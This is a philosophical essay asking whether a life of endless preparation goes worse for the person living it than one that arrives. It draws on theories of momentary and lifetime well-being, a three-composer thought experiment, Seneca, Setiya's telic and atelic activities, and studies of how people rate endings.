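# The shape of a life and the value of arriving rather than preparing

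## How well a moment goes and how well a life goes

In philosophy, a person's well-being is how well things go for that person. The word "for" matters a great deal here. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* is a painting by Vermeer: its serenity is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Moral goodness comes apart from well-being too. A gift to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, while it stays an open question whether giving the money was good for the donor. In the same way an opera can be a masterpiece and someone can still ask whether the composer's life went well for the composer. (Philosophers also speak of "welfare" and "prudential value", and mean much the same thing.)

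Philosophers disagree about what makes things go well for a person. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, and hold that these benefit people whether or not they want them.

A question about time also arises for all of these theories. People say that a friend is doing well now, that she is having a good year, or that she had a good life. Velleman begins *Well-Being and Time* (1991) by asking how these judgements fit together. He asks whether a good day is simply one on which a person is well off most of the time, whether a good week needs anything more than good days that outweigh the bad ones, and whether a good life is a run of good years.

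Momentary well-being is how well off someone is at a particular moment, and lifetime well-being is how well her life as a whole goes for her. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble uses "periodic well-being" for how well off she is over the days, years and chapters in between.

### Adding up the moments

If the answer to Velleman's questions is yes, well-being is additive. Cut a life into short stretches of equal length, with no gaps and no overlaps, and let *w*₁ be the person's well-being in the first stretch, *w*₂ in the second, and so on to the last. Additivity is the claim that lifetime well-being, *W*, equals the sum:

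*W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

On a graph with age along the bottom and momentary well-being up the side, *W* is the area under the curve.

Hedonism gives the simplest account of how the value of a life depends on its moments. In lecture notes from an MIT philosophy course, the value of an episode of pleasure is its duration in seconds multiplied by its intensity, pains count the same way but negatively, and the value of the life is the total. An hour of pleasure at intensity 2 is worth 7,200, the same as two hours at intensity 1. The notes put question marks in place of a unit of intensity. According to Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, Fred Feldman, one of the best-known defenders of this sort of hedonism, holds that intensities fall on a ratio scale, on which "twice as pleasant" makes sense.

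Additivity is the claim that the value of a life equals the sum of the values of its moments. It leaves open whether we add up the moments to get the value of the life, or judge the life as a whole and then divide its value among the moments. Velleman denies that the two totals have to match, though he allows that they might by accident. He also allows one exception, a person whom others keep semiconscious and inactive from birth to death. That life has almost no structure, so its value can depend only on the good and bad moments in it.

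Atomism is a little more than addition. It is the view that the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments, each assessed on its own, whatever their order. Raibley describes atomists as people who accept three claims:

- Momentary well-being comes first in explanation. A life goes well because its moments do, and no moment gets its value from the life around it.
- A moment's well-being depends only on what is going on at that moment. Nothing earlier or later can change it.
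- Order makes no difference. Well-being over a longer time is a simple function of well-being in the smallest stretches, and shuffling them leaves the result alone.

Raibley counts a theory as holistic to the extent that it departs from these claims, rather than treating them as a strict definition. The third claim is also broader than additivity, because averaging the moments ignores their order just as summing them does. Suppose six decades of a life score 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, for a sum of 36 and an average of 6. A seventh decade at 5 would raise the sum to 41 but lower the average to just under 5.9, so the two methods disagree about whether the extra decade improves the life. Reversing the order of the original six decades, however, would change neither figure.

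### Three composers

Suppose three people each have those same six scores. They all begin to study composition at twenty and live to eighty, and each score is a person's average momentary well-being over one decade. The scores are invented: 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, for a total of 36.

The first composer trains for twenty years, then writes an opera and sees it staged.

The second composer also trains for twenty years, and then keeps preparing. She fills notebooks with sketches and learns a new style every few years. She has several plots in mind but commits to none, because choosing one would rule out the others. She enjoys all this exactly as much as the first composer enjoys writing and rehearsing, but at eighty she has not written the opera.

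The third composer trains for the same twenty years and then gives up music. She has good luck unrelated to her training, perhaps an inheritance, and moment by moment her later decades go as well as those of the other two.

Is the second life worse for the person who lives it? And if it is, what makes it worse?

An atomist would say that the second composer has lost nothing, because all three lives total 36. Many people will want to reject that conclusion, but several of the obvious objections fail. Preferring lives that improve gives no reason to rank one of these above another, because the scores rise in the same steps in all three. The public does lose an opera, but the question is about the composer's loss, not the public's.

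The third composer also has no opera, so her life tests whether the missing opera is all that is wrong with the second life. If it were, the third life would suffer from it equally. Anyone who feels differently about the two must be responding to something else, perhaps what became of the training, or perhaps the fact that the third composer let go of the project while the second spent sixty years about to begin it. It is not obvious which life this difference favors, since the second composer at least stayed with music, but the third stopped waiting.

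*The Narrative Calculus* (Kauppinen 2014) retells an example from Simon Keller that resembles the first and third composers. Two authors set out to publish a novel. Bill succeeds, and his life improves in other ways as a result. Steve fails to finish, but he wins the lottery, enjoys the same benefits as Bill and forgets about the book. Keller thinks Bill's life is the better one. Neither author is like the second composer, whose case may be harder because nothing ever goes wrong. She just hasn't started her opera yet, so she has no failure to forget, as Steve does.

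### Two ways to be a holist

Holists reject atomism because they think relations among the parts of a life also help to determine its value. Kauppinen takes atomism to combine the claim that a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments with the claim that how well each moment goes doesn't depend on other moments, and so finds two main ways to reject it.

Internalist holists accept that how well a moment goes depends only on that moment, but they deny that lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being. On this view, all three composers really do have scores of 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, but lifetime well-being includes something that the scores leave out. In the simplest version, a life is worth 36 plus or minus an amount that depends on how its parts bear on one another. Velleman is an internalist holist, but he would not accept this version because he doubts that any formula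 leads from the scores to the value of the life. Raibley mentions a more radical possibility, that momentary and lifetime well-being are unconnected, so a person could do well at every moment and badly overall. That description is tempting for someone who thinks the second composer's life went badly.

Externalist holists accept that a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments, but they think what happens at one time can affect how good another time was for the person. For illustration, suppose the first composer's two decades of training were worth 6 each instead of 5 because the opera eventually came. Her total is then 38. The second composer's training led nowhere, so her two decades might stay at 5 each, or fall to 4 each and leave her with 34. Kauppinen is an externalist holist, and in his own theory he tries to specify which relations between events raise or lower the scores.

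Both kinds of holist can rank the three lives in the same order, but they disagree about how well off someone is at a given moment. If the first two composers, at thirty, spend the same afternoon doing the same exercises with the same pleasure, an internalist says that they are equally well off that afternoon, whatever happens later. An externalist may say that the afternoon is better for one of them, depending on what happens later, and that nobody can yet know which.

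Velleman finds that second verdict hard to believe. People do not say that a woman's miserable childhood wasn't so bad after all just because her childhood hopes came true when she was forty, though they may say that her later life made up for it. Raibley agrees that Velleman's view has the advantage of letting us judge a moment without waiting for the rest of the life, but he finds it "somewhat mysterious" that well-being at a time and well-being over time should be so disconnected.

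Jeff McMahan, whom Kauppinen cites, raises a stronger objection to the same point. Velleman lets later events change the value of a past decade. A decade and a moment are both stretches of a life, so why can't later events change the value of a moment too? Velleman's best answer is probably that people live in each present moment and also look over their lives as a whole, and that each point of view has its own authority about what is good for them. That explains why someone might care about both, but it is less clear that it shows later events can't change a moment's value.

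### Why the equal scores are open to dispute

The example stipulates equal scores to keep that factor constant, but some philosophers would not grant the stipulation. If someone objects that the first composer must have been happier on opening night, we can suppose that the second composer got an equal thrill from her sketches. But that works only if the scores measure something the second composer can have in equal amounts, which is doubtful on some theories of well-being.

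Hedonists can most easily accept that the three composers have equal scores, since for them this just means equal balances of pleasure over pain. Externalist holists can accept it only if the scores measure what Kauppinen calls "atomic value", which is momentary value that depends on nothing outside the moment. They can grant this and still deny that the composers are equal in momentary well-being. Comparisons of the two kinds of holism should use this narrow reading, because otherwise stipulating equal scores would rule out externalist holism from the start.

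On an objective-list theory that counts achievement as a benefit, the second composer would need more of some other good, perhaps friendship or knowledge, in place of a finished opera. She would need just the right amount at the right time, which is possible but makes her life a less natural match for the first composer's than the example suggests. Hersch and Weltman (2022) go further in *A new well-being atomism*. Though atomists, they hold that a Nobel Prize can raise the winner's well-being at every later moment, in light of the work behind it, even if the winner rarely thinks about it. If an opera has the same effect, the first composer's later decades should score above 7, and her life has the higher total when the scores are simply added up.

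Desire theorists also have to say when a satisfied desire benefits someone. If the first composer wants, at twenty-five, to write an opera, and it reaches the stage when she is fifty, the benefit might come at twenty-five, when she formed the desire, or at fifty, when it was satisfied. One common answer is that the benefit comes while the desire and its object overlap. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) discusses cases where they never overlap because the desire has gone by the time its object arrives. If the benefit comes when the desire is formed, the first composer is already better off than the second when they are both students, and their scores in their twenties could be equal only if the second had some other satisfied desire that made up the difference.

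Bramble would reject the scores. He argues that there is no momentary or periodic well-being, only lifetime well-being. His two arguments are that well-being at a time has no normative significance of its own, and that nobody has a credible theory of what it would consist in. This is a minority position. Most writers on the subject take momentary well-being for granted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a reply to Bramble by Ben Bradley, a prominent atomist. If Bramble is right, there are no momentary scores to hold equal, and we have to ask directly which of the three lives went best for the person who lived it.

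## What preparing and arriving are

The complaint against the second composer is old. The Roman Stoic Seneca, writing to his friend Lucilius in the first century, liked to end a letter with a borrowed saying, often from Epicurus, the founder of a rival school. At the end of the thirteenth of his *Epistles*, he passes on the remark that the fool "is always getting ready to live", and asks Lucilius to think of old men who are even then preparing for a political career, travel or business. He doesn't name the source, and only hints that it is one of Epicurus's less famous lines. In the twenty-third letter he openly credits Epicurus with a similar remark, that people who are always beginning to live live badly. Seneca explains that their lives are always incomplete, and that someone who has only just begun to live cannot be ready to die.

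In *On the Shortness of Life*, Seneca argues that life is long enough for very great things, but that people waste most of it. He rejects the common complaint that nature gives people too little time, so that life runs out just as they are getting ready for it.

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious thinker, observes in the *Pensées* that people use the present as a means and treat only the future as an end. He concludes that they never live but only hope to live, and that because they are always preparing to be happy, they never are. If people use every moment to prepare for a later one, they have no moment left to enjoy what they were preparing for.

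Taken literally, these sayings can't be true of anyone. The old man planning his journey is alive the whole time, eating dinner and talking to his friends. It is more useful to ask what particular thing someone is getting ready for and whether he ever does it.

Preparation is activity whose point is to make a later activity possible or better. Arrival is doing or completing the thing one was preparing for. Both terms are relative to an aim. Passing a conservatory's entrance exam is an arrival for someone who has spent a year practising for it, and it is also preparation for a career in music. So we can't tell whether someone spent an afternoon preparing until we know what the afternoon was for. An activity that happens to help with a later one isn't preparation unless that was its point. A child who reads novels for pleasure may become a novelist, and the reading may have helped enormously,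 but she wasn't preparing for anything.

Finishing things is also different from arriving. The second composer finishes many notebooks, but none of them is an arrival relative to the opera.

### A man who waits

Henry James's story "The Beast in the Jungle" (1903) is about a life that never gets to its main event. John Marcher has believed since he was young that something rare and strange, possibly terrible, is lying in wait for him like a beast. He once told this to May Bartram, a woman he met in Italy, and when they meet again ten years later, she agrees to watch for it with him. They grow old together, but he never proposes to her, because he thinks a man should not take a lady along on a tiger hunt. When she is dying, she stands in front of him and gives him a last chance to see what she is offering, and he waits for her to explain. Afterwards she tells him that the thing has already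 happened. Much later, at her grave, he sees the grief on the face of a stranger visiting another tomb and understands that he was the man to whom nothing was ever going to happen, and that he could have escaped this by loving her.

Marcher hardly prepares, in the sense just defined. He doesn't practise or learn anything for what is coming; he just keeps himself free for it. Because he is waiting for an event, he can't do anything to start it, whereas the second composer could start her opera at any time. But both treat the present as the time before the thing that counts.

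The story also shows how one activity can have a different point for each person doing it. Marcher and May share the same evenings and conversations. For him the evenings are a vigil, while for her, since she loves him, they are already what she wants. But the difference can't be entirely a matter of attitude, because Marcher failed to see that May's company was worth having for its own sake and used it to help him wait. He also never aimed at the good he missed, so his loss is a case of unrealized potential, which "failing to arrive" only partly describes.

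### Activities that finish and activities that don't

Aristotle draws a distinction in Book IX of the *Metaphysics* that helps with May's evenings. He separates actions that have a limit from actions in which the end is already present. Slimming is his example of an action with a limit, because someone who is slimming is not yet slim. He tests for the difference using verb tenses. A person who is seeing something has at the same time seen it, and a person who is thinking has thought, but a person who is learning something has not yet learnt it. Aristotle calls slimming, learning, walking and building "movements", and says that every movement is incomplete. He calls the others "actualities", and they include living well and being happy.

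So by Aristotle's test, anyone who is living well has already lived well, and doesn't need to wait until the end of life to say so. Seneca gives similar advice in his twelfth letter. He describes a man named Pacuvius, who held a funeral feast for himself every day and had his attendants carry him to bed while they sang that he had lived his life. Seneca thinks people should do this from better motives, and go to sleep able to say "I have lived".

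The contemporary version of the distinction comes from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who borrows the words "telic" and "atelic" from linguistics in *The Midlife Crisis* (2014). A telic activity, such as walking home, writing an essay or getting a job, aims at an end point and is over when it reaches it. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk, spending time with friends or studying philosophy, has no end point. Someone can stop doing it but can't finish it, and while she does it, she is already doing everything it requires. Setiya also counts as telic the projects whose end point nobody can reach, such as listing all the prime numbers. He is cautious about whether this is what Aristotle meant, since the passage is notoriously difficult. Aristotle puts walking among the incomplete movements, and Setiya, following the scholar Aryeh Kosman, takes him to mean walking from one place to another.

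It is tempting to match preparation with telic activities and arrival with atelic ones, but the two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Telic | Atelic |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | passing the entrance exam | keeping one's voice in shape for future roles |
| Arrival | finishing the opera | singing in an opera company, raising a child |

The definition of arrival includes both "doing" and "completing" because some of the things people prepare for are ongoing activities and others are works to be finished. A woman who trains as a midwife arrives when she begins attending births, and she doesn't have to finish anything. Someone who trains for twenty years to write an opera and then writes half of it has perhaps partly arrived, though most composers would want to finish it.

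### Five ways of not arriving

A person who prepares for something may fail to arrive for very different reasons. Suppose again that the aim is an opera.

- **Death intervenes.** Pascal himself is an example. He died at thirty-nine, and the *Pensées* are largely notes for a defence of Christianity that he did not live to write.
- **Other people prevent it.** A censor bans the opera, or the only conservatory in the country refuses to admit women.
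- **She abandons the aim for a reason.** She learns what composing for the stage involves, and finds that she doesn't care for it.
- **She replaces the aim.** She begins teaching to pay the rent, and teaching becomes what she wants to do.
- **She always puts off the start.** She still means to write it. She means to write it next year.

The complaint is about the person who always puts off the start. When Seneca remarks that life runs out just when people are getting ready, he blames the way they spend their time, not death. In the twenty-second letter he says that nobody has anything finished because we keep putting our undertakings off into the future. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine giving the person ten more years. Pascal might well have had a book by the end of them, while the composer who always puts off the start would have more notebooks.

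Abandoning an aim for a reason leaves nothing missing in the relevant sense, because she no longer has the aim. An example in a paper on meaning in life comes close to this. Parmer (2021), in *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, describes Sophie, who falls in love with philosophy as an undergraduate by reading Nietzsche and Kierkegaard. Then she finds out that doing it well means archives, the prose of Kant and Hegel, and arguments that her opponents can always reasonably resist, and gradually she stops caring about it. If she left at that point, nobody should accuse her of a failure to arrive. (Parmer has her stay, which matters to his argument.)

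Replacing an aim is usually harmless too, and training for the old aim is often useful for the new one. But someone who replaces her aim every five years, each time just before the real work would begin, is putting off the start, and the complaint applies to her. Seneca writes of such people, who lay new foundations for their lives every day.

In practice it can be hard to tell which of these happened. If the second composer had died at forty-five, her friends might have said that death cut her off, and perhaps she would have begun at forty-six. Each of her delays may even have been reasonable when she made it. The differences also may not matter as much to well-being as they do to blame. To call someone a fool is to criticize how she conducts her life. The opera goes unwritten whether its composer dies too soon or never gets around to it, so anyone who thinks that putting things off makes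 a life worse *for the person* needs to say whether the composer who delayed is worse off than the one who died.

### What is wrong with finishing

All of this assumes that arriving is good. Setiya gives the most serious argument that a life of arrivals has a defect of its own.

Setiya begins with a kind of midlife crisis in which a person sees good reasons for each thing she does, and mostly succeeds, but the whole sequence still seems empty to her. His model is John Stuart Mill, who at twenty asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about at once, and realized that he would not. Setiya also imagines a scientist who cares about discovery for its own sake. She solves one problem, moves on to another, and begins to wonder what it comes to. A final theory would not help, because it would leave her wondering what to do next, and immortality would only give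 her more of the same.

Why should success feel like this? Setiya takes a clue from the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that people swing between pain, when they want what they do not have, and boredom, when they get it. Setiya finds the talk of pain exaggerated. His scientist can prefer a solution to her present ignorance without suffering from the lack of it, and she can enjoy each step towards it. But he keeps the structure of Schopenhauer's thought:

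1. What gives a person's days a purpose is having goals.
2. When she pursues a goal, she either fails or succeeds.
3. If she succeeds, the goal is over, and can no longer guide anything she does.
4. So by trying to complete the projects that matter most to her, she is trying to remove them from her life.

He compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". She can always find another project, but that doesn't help, because she will treat it the same way.

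If this is right, Seneca may have criticized the wrong people. On opening night the first composer loses what has organized her life since she was twenty, while the second composer, at eighty, still has her opera to work on.

Setiya's remedy is to invest more deeply in atelic activities, which often means doing the same things for a different reason. He advises that someone who studies Aristotle in order to write an essay should instead write the essay in order to study Aristotle. Friends who build a matchstick model of a baseball stadium can do it in order to spend time together. A person can also think back on a finished project and appreciate it, which is atelic too. In *Midlife*, the 2017 book that grew out of the paper, he recommends finding meaning "in the process, not the project", as quoted in Times Higher Education's review.

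He does not recommend giving up projects. He told MIT News, in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, that it matters that *some* of the important things in a person's life are atelic. In the paper he accepts that completing things may have value of its own. He is tempted to think that people in an ideal life could treat telic activities purely as means, but he has a good deal of self-doubt about this. He also admits that people can't simply decide what to care about, and that his remedy does nothing about fear of death or the lives they will never lead.

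So the argument gives the second composer less comfort than it first seemed to. The opera she looks forward to is a telic end, and she has gone sixty years without reaching it. On Setiya's account, atelic ends are attractive because a person already has what she wants from them, but the composer never has what she wants from the opera. She escapes the emptiness of having finished only by staying in the position Setiya wants to free people from, where fulfilment is never in the present.

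Parmer's view is friendlier to her. He thinks that something fulfills a person when she cares about it and does what her caring disposes her to do. *Becoming* more fulfilled is a process. Roughly, she is in it when she aims to do certain activities well, when doing them well is itself good for the thing she cares about, and when it requires her to care more deeply or richly than she has so far, or to do more. Parmer argues that this process makes a life meaningful for the person living it even if it stops halfway. In his version of Sophie's story, she resolves to persist with philosophy after her love for it has gone, because it mattered to her for so long. Parmer says that even if a truck kills her before the love comes back, her persistence made her life more meaningful than quitting would have. The process has an end point, but a person can be in it without getting that far, just as a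 host who runs out of bitters halfway through was still making cocktails for the party.

He even suggests that reaching the end point can be a problem. He imagines two concert pianists. One is a journeyman, whose playing and whose care for it are still developing. The other is a master whose playing and care will never change again. The master's life is already very meaningful, but on his view further playing adds nothing, and he thinks she might reasonably envy the journeyman. (Real masters, he notes, usually keep changing what it is to play well.)

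The second composer seems to do rather well on this view. She learns new styles, presumably tries to use them well, and may care about music more richly at sixty than she did at thirty. Marcher does badly because he isn't trying to do anything well. But Parmer's claim is about meaning in life, which may or may not be part of well-being, and he presents becoming more fulfilled as one source of meaning, possibly among others. So Parmer gives a reason to think that the composer's life is far from empty, but something may still be missing from it.

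### Practice, projects and what they are for

The most direct reply to Setiya is that a finished project can remain part of a person's life. In *Against Seizing the Day*, Kauppinen accepts Setiya's description for projects that people take on just to have done them, like having been to Paris, but most projects are different. Finishing a degree may show someone which problems are worth working on and prepare her to work on them. It may also make her better at whatever she does next. Some aims are also open-ended. A person learning an instrument always has another technique to master, and she builds on the ones she has already learned.

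This is a good reply, but it would be dangerous to rely on it alone. If a finished project counts only because of what it leads to, every arrival becomes preparation again, and we are back with Pascal's people. Something in the chain has to be worth doing whatever it leads to. Kauppinen avoids this problem because he thinks the aims must be worthwhile in themselves, but a defence of projects purely in terms of progress would not.

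His other point suits the definition of arrival better. Many projects end by starting an activity that has no set end. The suitor marries and then has a marriage to look after, and the claimant who wins the throne has to govern. Kauppinen calls pursuits like governing, parenting or running a dog shelter "weakly atelic". A person can't complete them, but she does them for the sake of a value, such as friendship or good government, and can do them well or badly. He contrasts Jane Austen's novels, which end with a wedding, with *Madame Bovary*, which begins with one and follows a woman who can't manage what comes after. Completing such a project ends the pursuit but keeps its point, because the person can now do what she was preparing for.

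Some projects, such as operas, do just finish. But a person can be doing two things at once. While the first composer writes her opera she is also composing, which is atelic and so isn't completed when the opera is. This is more or less Setiya's remedy, but the two activities are less independent than it might suggest. Kauppinen argues that a philosopher who thinks it makes no difference whether she solves her problem can't coherently throw herself into working on it, and that futility is therefore "contagious" from the telic activity to the atelic one. Setiya concedes that nobody can simply do philosophy without doing something like reading a book, working through a problem or writing a paper. So composing as a way of life probably requires the composer to care about finishing something, even if it is only songs.

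Suppose an amateur pianist plays every evening for forty years and never gives a concert. She plays for the sake of playing, so it would be a mistake to assume that her practice was for performance and that she spent her life preparing without arriving. She arrived, if that is the word, on the first evening she could get through a piece she liked. Parmer makes a similar point about Richard Taylor's version of Sisyphus, in which the gods kindly give him a desire to roll stones. The stone never stays at the top of the hill, but this Sisyphus wants to roll it up over and over, and Parmer points out that he succeeds. A Sisyphus who wanted the stone to stay at the top would make the same climbs and always fail.

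The claim about arriving therefore has to be much narrower than Seneca's. It applies to someone who still holds a particular aim, could begin but keeps putting it off, and values her preparation largely because of that aim. For her, arriving may mean doing the thing rather than finishing it. The claim doesn't imply that a life with more completed projects is better, and it is not a criticism of people who practise for the love of it.

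Whether the claim applies to the second composer depends on why she keeps her notebooks, which the example left open. Suppose she became convinced, at sixty, that the opera will never exist. If she goes back to her notebooks the next morning with the same interest, she has been doing what she wanted all along, but if they now look pointless to her, she was preparing. Her reaction would probably be mixed, since most people's reasons are, and in that case the claim applies to her to the extent that the notebooks were for the opera.

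## Whether a life that improves is better than one that declines

People usually prepare for something because they expect it to be better than the preparation. A life of endless preparation may therefore go badly because it never improves in the way the person was working towards. That explanation works only if improvement is valuable in itself, beyond the good times that come with it, and only if a life without an arrival cannot improve.

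### Two politicians and two lives

Michael Slote compares two politicians in "Goods and Lives" (1982), which Velleman discusses in *Well-Being and Time*. One spends his early career out of power, wins office late, does things of great value there, and dies at a decent old age while still in the job. The other wins the same office when he is young and also does much good, but he loses it while still young and never gets it back. Slote thinks we naturally consider the first man more fortunate.

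Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and setbacks in early adulthood, then turns to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through a disastrous midlife to a miserable old age. Velleman stipulates that both contain the same total of momentary well-being, and expects most people to think the rising life is better. He doesn't insist that they are right. His argument requires only that their judgement be reasonable to consider, because if well-being were additive, it would be wrong by definition.

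The idea that endings matter is much older. In Herodotus's *Histories*, from the fifth century BC, Croesus, the rich king of Lydia, shows his treasure to the Athenian statesman Solon and asks who is the happiest person he has met. Solon names Tellus, an Athenian who lived to see his grandchildren and died winning a battle, and then Cleobis and Biton, brothers who pulled their mother's cart to a festival, received everyone's praise, and died in their sleep the same night. He refuses to call Croesus happy before he knows how Croesus's life ends, and Croesus later loses a son and then his kingdom.

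Solon may mean only that a king's luck can change. Someone who measures a life by adding up how good its moments are can agree with that, since nobody knows the total until the life is over. But Cleobis and Biton died young and can't have had a large total, so Solon seems to think they did well partly because of when they died.

Slote explains his own case by saying that people automatically give more weight to what happens late in life. Velleman points out that this could mean two things. It could mean that the same office benefits a man more at sixty than at thirty, in which case his later years have higher scores and we can still add them up. Or it could mean that two benefits that raise his well-being by the same amount at the time still add different amounts to the value of his life. Only the second reading conflicts with additivity, and Velleman takes it to be what Slote means.

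### Three rules

Suppose we want a rule that uses the scores and favors the rising life. For example, the composers' scores of 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 add up to 36 whether they rise or fall.

The simplest rule gives each decade a weight. Suppose the three early decades count for 0.9 each and the three later ones for 1.1. A rising life that totals 16 over the early decades and 20 over the later ones is then worth 0.9 × 16 + 1.1 × 20 = 36.4, while a falling life with those totals reversed is worth 35.6.

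Another rule adds a trend bonus to the plain sum, for example half the difference between the totals for the later three decades and the earlier three. The rising life then gets 36 + ½(20 − 16) = 38, and the falling life gets 36 + ½(16 − 20) = 34.

These look like different ideas, since one is about *when* good things happen and the other is about the *direction* a life takes. But adding half of the later total and subtracting half of the earlier total is the same as counting the later decades at 1.5 and the earlier ones at 0.5:

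36 + ½(20 − 16) = 1.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 16 = 38

So the trend bonus is a weighted sum with stronger weights. Two people who use these two descriptions will rank all lives of this length in the same order, and can disagree only about the reasons for that order.

Joshua Glasgow, who thinks that improvement is good for a person in its own right, has a slightly different view. He counts every gain in well-being as good and every loss as bad, in addition to the levels they lead to. In the simplest version, equal gains and losses count equally, so the ups and downs in the middle cancel out and leave the last score minus the first. Adding this to the levels gives another weighted sum, with extra weight on the last decade and less on the first.

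Fletcher's *All's Well That Ends Well?* defends a third kind of rule, which he calls End of Life. On this view, how well off someone is at the end of her life contributes more to her lifetime well-being than how well off she is at any other point. If we treat her last decade as the end and count it double, we get these results.

| Rule | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 36 | 36 |
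| Early decades × 0.9, later decades × 1.1 | 36.4 | 35.6 |
| Sum plus trend bonus | 38 | 34 |
| Last decade counts double | 43 | 41 |

Fletcher, though, thinks a decade is far too long to count as the end of a life. For him, the end means the end of conscious experience, and perhaps only its last hours. If two lives have equal sums, any extra weight on those hours favors the one that ends better. But Fletcher wants the extra weight to do more than break ties. He thinks it can be better to die fully aware than to live a few more days with only basic sensory pleasure.

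We can work out how much extra weight the end of a life must get for dying sooner to be better. Suppose the patient's well-being is now 7 per hour, she could live three more days at 1 per hour, and her last ten hours get the extra weight. If she dies now, those ten hours are worth 70 times the weight. If she lives on, they are worth only 70, the next sixty-two hours add 62, and her new last ten hours add 10 times the weight. Dying now is better if the weight is above 2.2, which is quite modest. The weight would have to be much larger to make up for losing years of life.

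Velleman argues against giving weight to dates. Suppose a politician who knows nothing about his life has to choose whether his ten years of success will come in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects that he would be indifferent. But if the successful decade scores 9 and every other decade scores 5, the trend rule values his life at 32 with the early success and 36 with the late one. Velleman thinks the politician would care only if he learned that the late success came at the top of a ladder and the early one at the top of a chute. On this view, an event's place in a life story gives it its meaning, and the rising curve is mostly a side effect of a better story.

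He also objects to what plain addition implies about childhood. If a life's value is a sum, every good year raises the lowest value the life could end up with, but nobody reads the first chapters of a biography and thinks that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good". I think this argument is weaker than it looks, at least for someone who prefers one of the rules above, because those rules are sums too. After decades at 5, 5 and 6, a person has already accumulated 16 points on plain addition and 8 on the trend rule. It also isn't obvious that counting early years this way is wrong. People do say of someone whose life later fell apart that at least she had a happy childhood.

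### How people rate endings

The evidence so far is what philosophers find natural to say, but psychologists have also asked other people. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated how desirable a life was. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with some mildly pleasant years added. The psychologists named this the "James Dean Effect", after the film actor who died in a car crash at twenty-four. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable with some moderately bad years added, an effect the psychologists named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

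Both results involve adding years, so they test more than order. A third result comes closer to the philosophers' question. Moderately intense years affected the ratings less when they came in the middle of a life than when they came at its end.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes one of the vignettes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and LitCharts summarizes it in a study guide to the book. Jen never marries, has no children, and is extremely happy until she dies instantly and painlessly in a car crash. Some people read that she died at thirty, and others that she died at sixty. In another version she lives five years longer, and those years are pleasant but less so than the rest. Participants judged how much *total* happiness she had experienced. Whether she died at thirty or sixty made no difference to their answers, but the five extra years lowered them substantially.

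These answers can't be right as judgments of a total. Thirty more extremely happy years must add happiness, and five slightly happy years can't take any away. People asked for a total seem to have given something closer to a typical level, with the latest years counting heavily. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the experiments to support trend or end-weighted rules. If people can't ignore the ending even when asked about a total, their preference for rising lives may come from the same habit, and they would then have it whether or not rising lives are better.

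It is also hard to justify the James Dean judgement using Fletcher's view. Suppose Jen's level is 8 until the crash and 2 in the five extra years, and the end of her life is again the last ten hours. Five years contain about 43,800 hours, so for the shorter life to be better, each of her last ten hours would have to count more than 1,400 times as much as an ordinary hour. Fletcher doesn't claim that the end matters nearly that much, so on his view most of the James Dean effect is probably a mistake.

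A later experiment by Rozin and Stellar (2009), *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, tested whether events after a person's death change how others rate the life. They had 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania rate eighteen very short life stories from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug for a painful disease at thirty-five, and the world praises him until he dies at seventy-five. The students rated how good this life was at 86.0 on average. In another version, people find out after his death that the drug causes birth defects, which discredits his work, and the average rating was 57.9. Posthumous events could also raise ratings. The average for Jose, a political activist who dies after forty years in a terrible prison, rose from 24.6 to 46.1 if his country later honored him as a hero and a martyr.

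The students changed their ratings of how much happiness the life contained too, though by less. Alex's happiness rating fell from 84.8 to 71.7. Something that happened after he died can't have made him less happy, so part of the effect must come from one judgement influencing another, or from difficulty ignoring what Alex never knew. Rozin and Stellar also checked whether people were judging the story rather than the life. They asked another 38 students how engaging each story was, and their answers had almost no correlation (0.06) with how good the life was rated.

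The raters were students judging lives described in a few sentences, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. But neither the trend nor the ending, as the rules define it, can explain what happened to Alex's rating. Nothing after his death changed any of his scores, so his curve was the same in both versions.

### What comes with a rising life

Hersch and Weltman argue in *It's Not the Slope that Matters* that an upward slope does not in itself make a life better. They think people are right to want several things that usually come with a rising life, but mistake these for a reason to want the rise itself.

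Hersch and Weltman borrow Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and ages backwards, and compare him with a Button who lives the same life in the usual direction. Forwards Button scores 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 in five stages from infancy to old age. Backwards Button scores 20, 15, 10, 5 and 2. Both lives total 52, and they say the two are equally good.

Most people would rather be Forwards Button because, at any moment of his life, better things lie ahead of him than lie ahead of Backwards Button. People reasonably want good things ahead of them, but they would want this whatever the shape of their life so far. If Backwards Button's luck turned halfway through, he would have good things ahead of him, even though his life would be V-shaped instead of steadily rising. People also want bad things to be behind them. A rising life puts them there, but so does a life that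 starts badly and then has ups and downs.

Finally, they want as much well-being as possible. If Backwards Button could swap lives with Forwards Button after two stages, he would get 20, 15, 10, 15 and 20, for a total of 80. Forwards Button would get 2, 5, 10, 5 and 2, for a total of 24. So at any moment it makes sense to want the rising life *from now on*. But this gives no reason to prefer one complete life to the other, since nobody who lives either from beginning to end gets 80.

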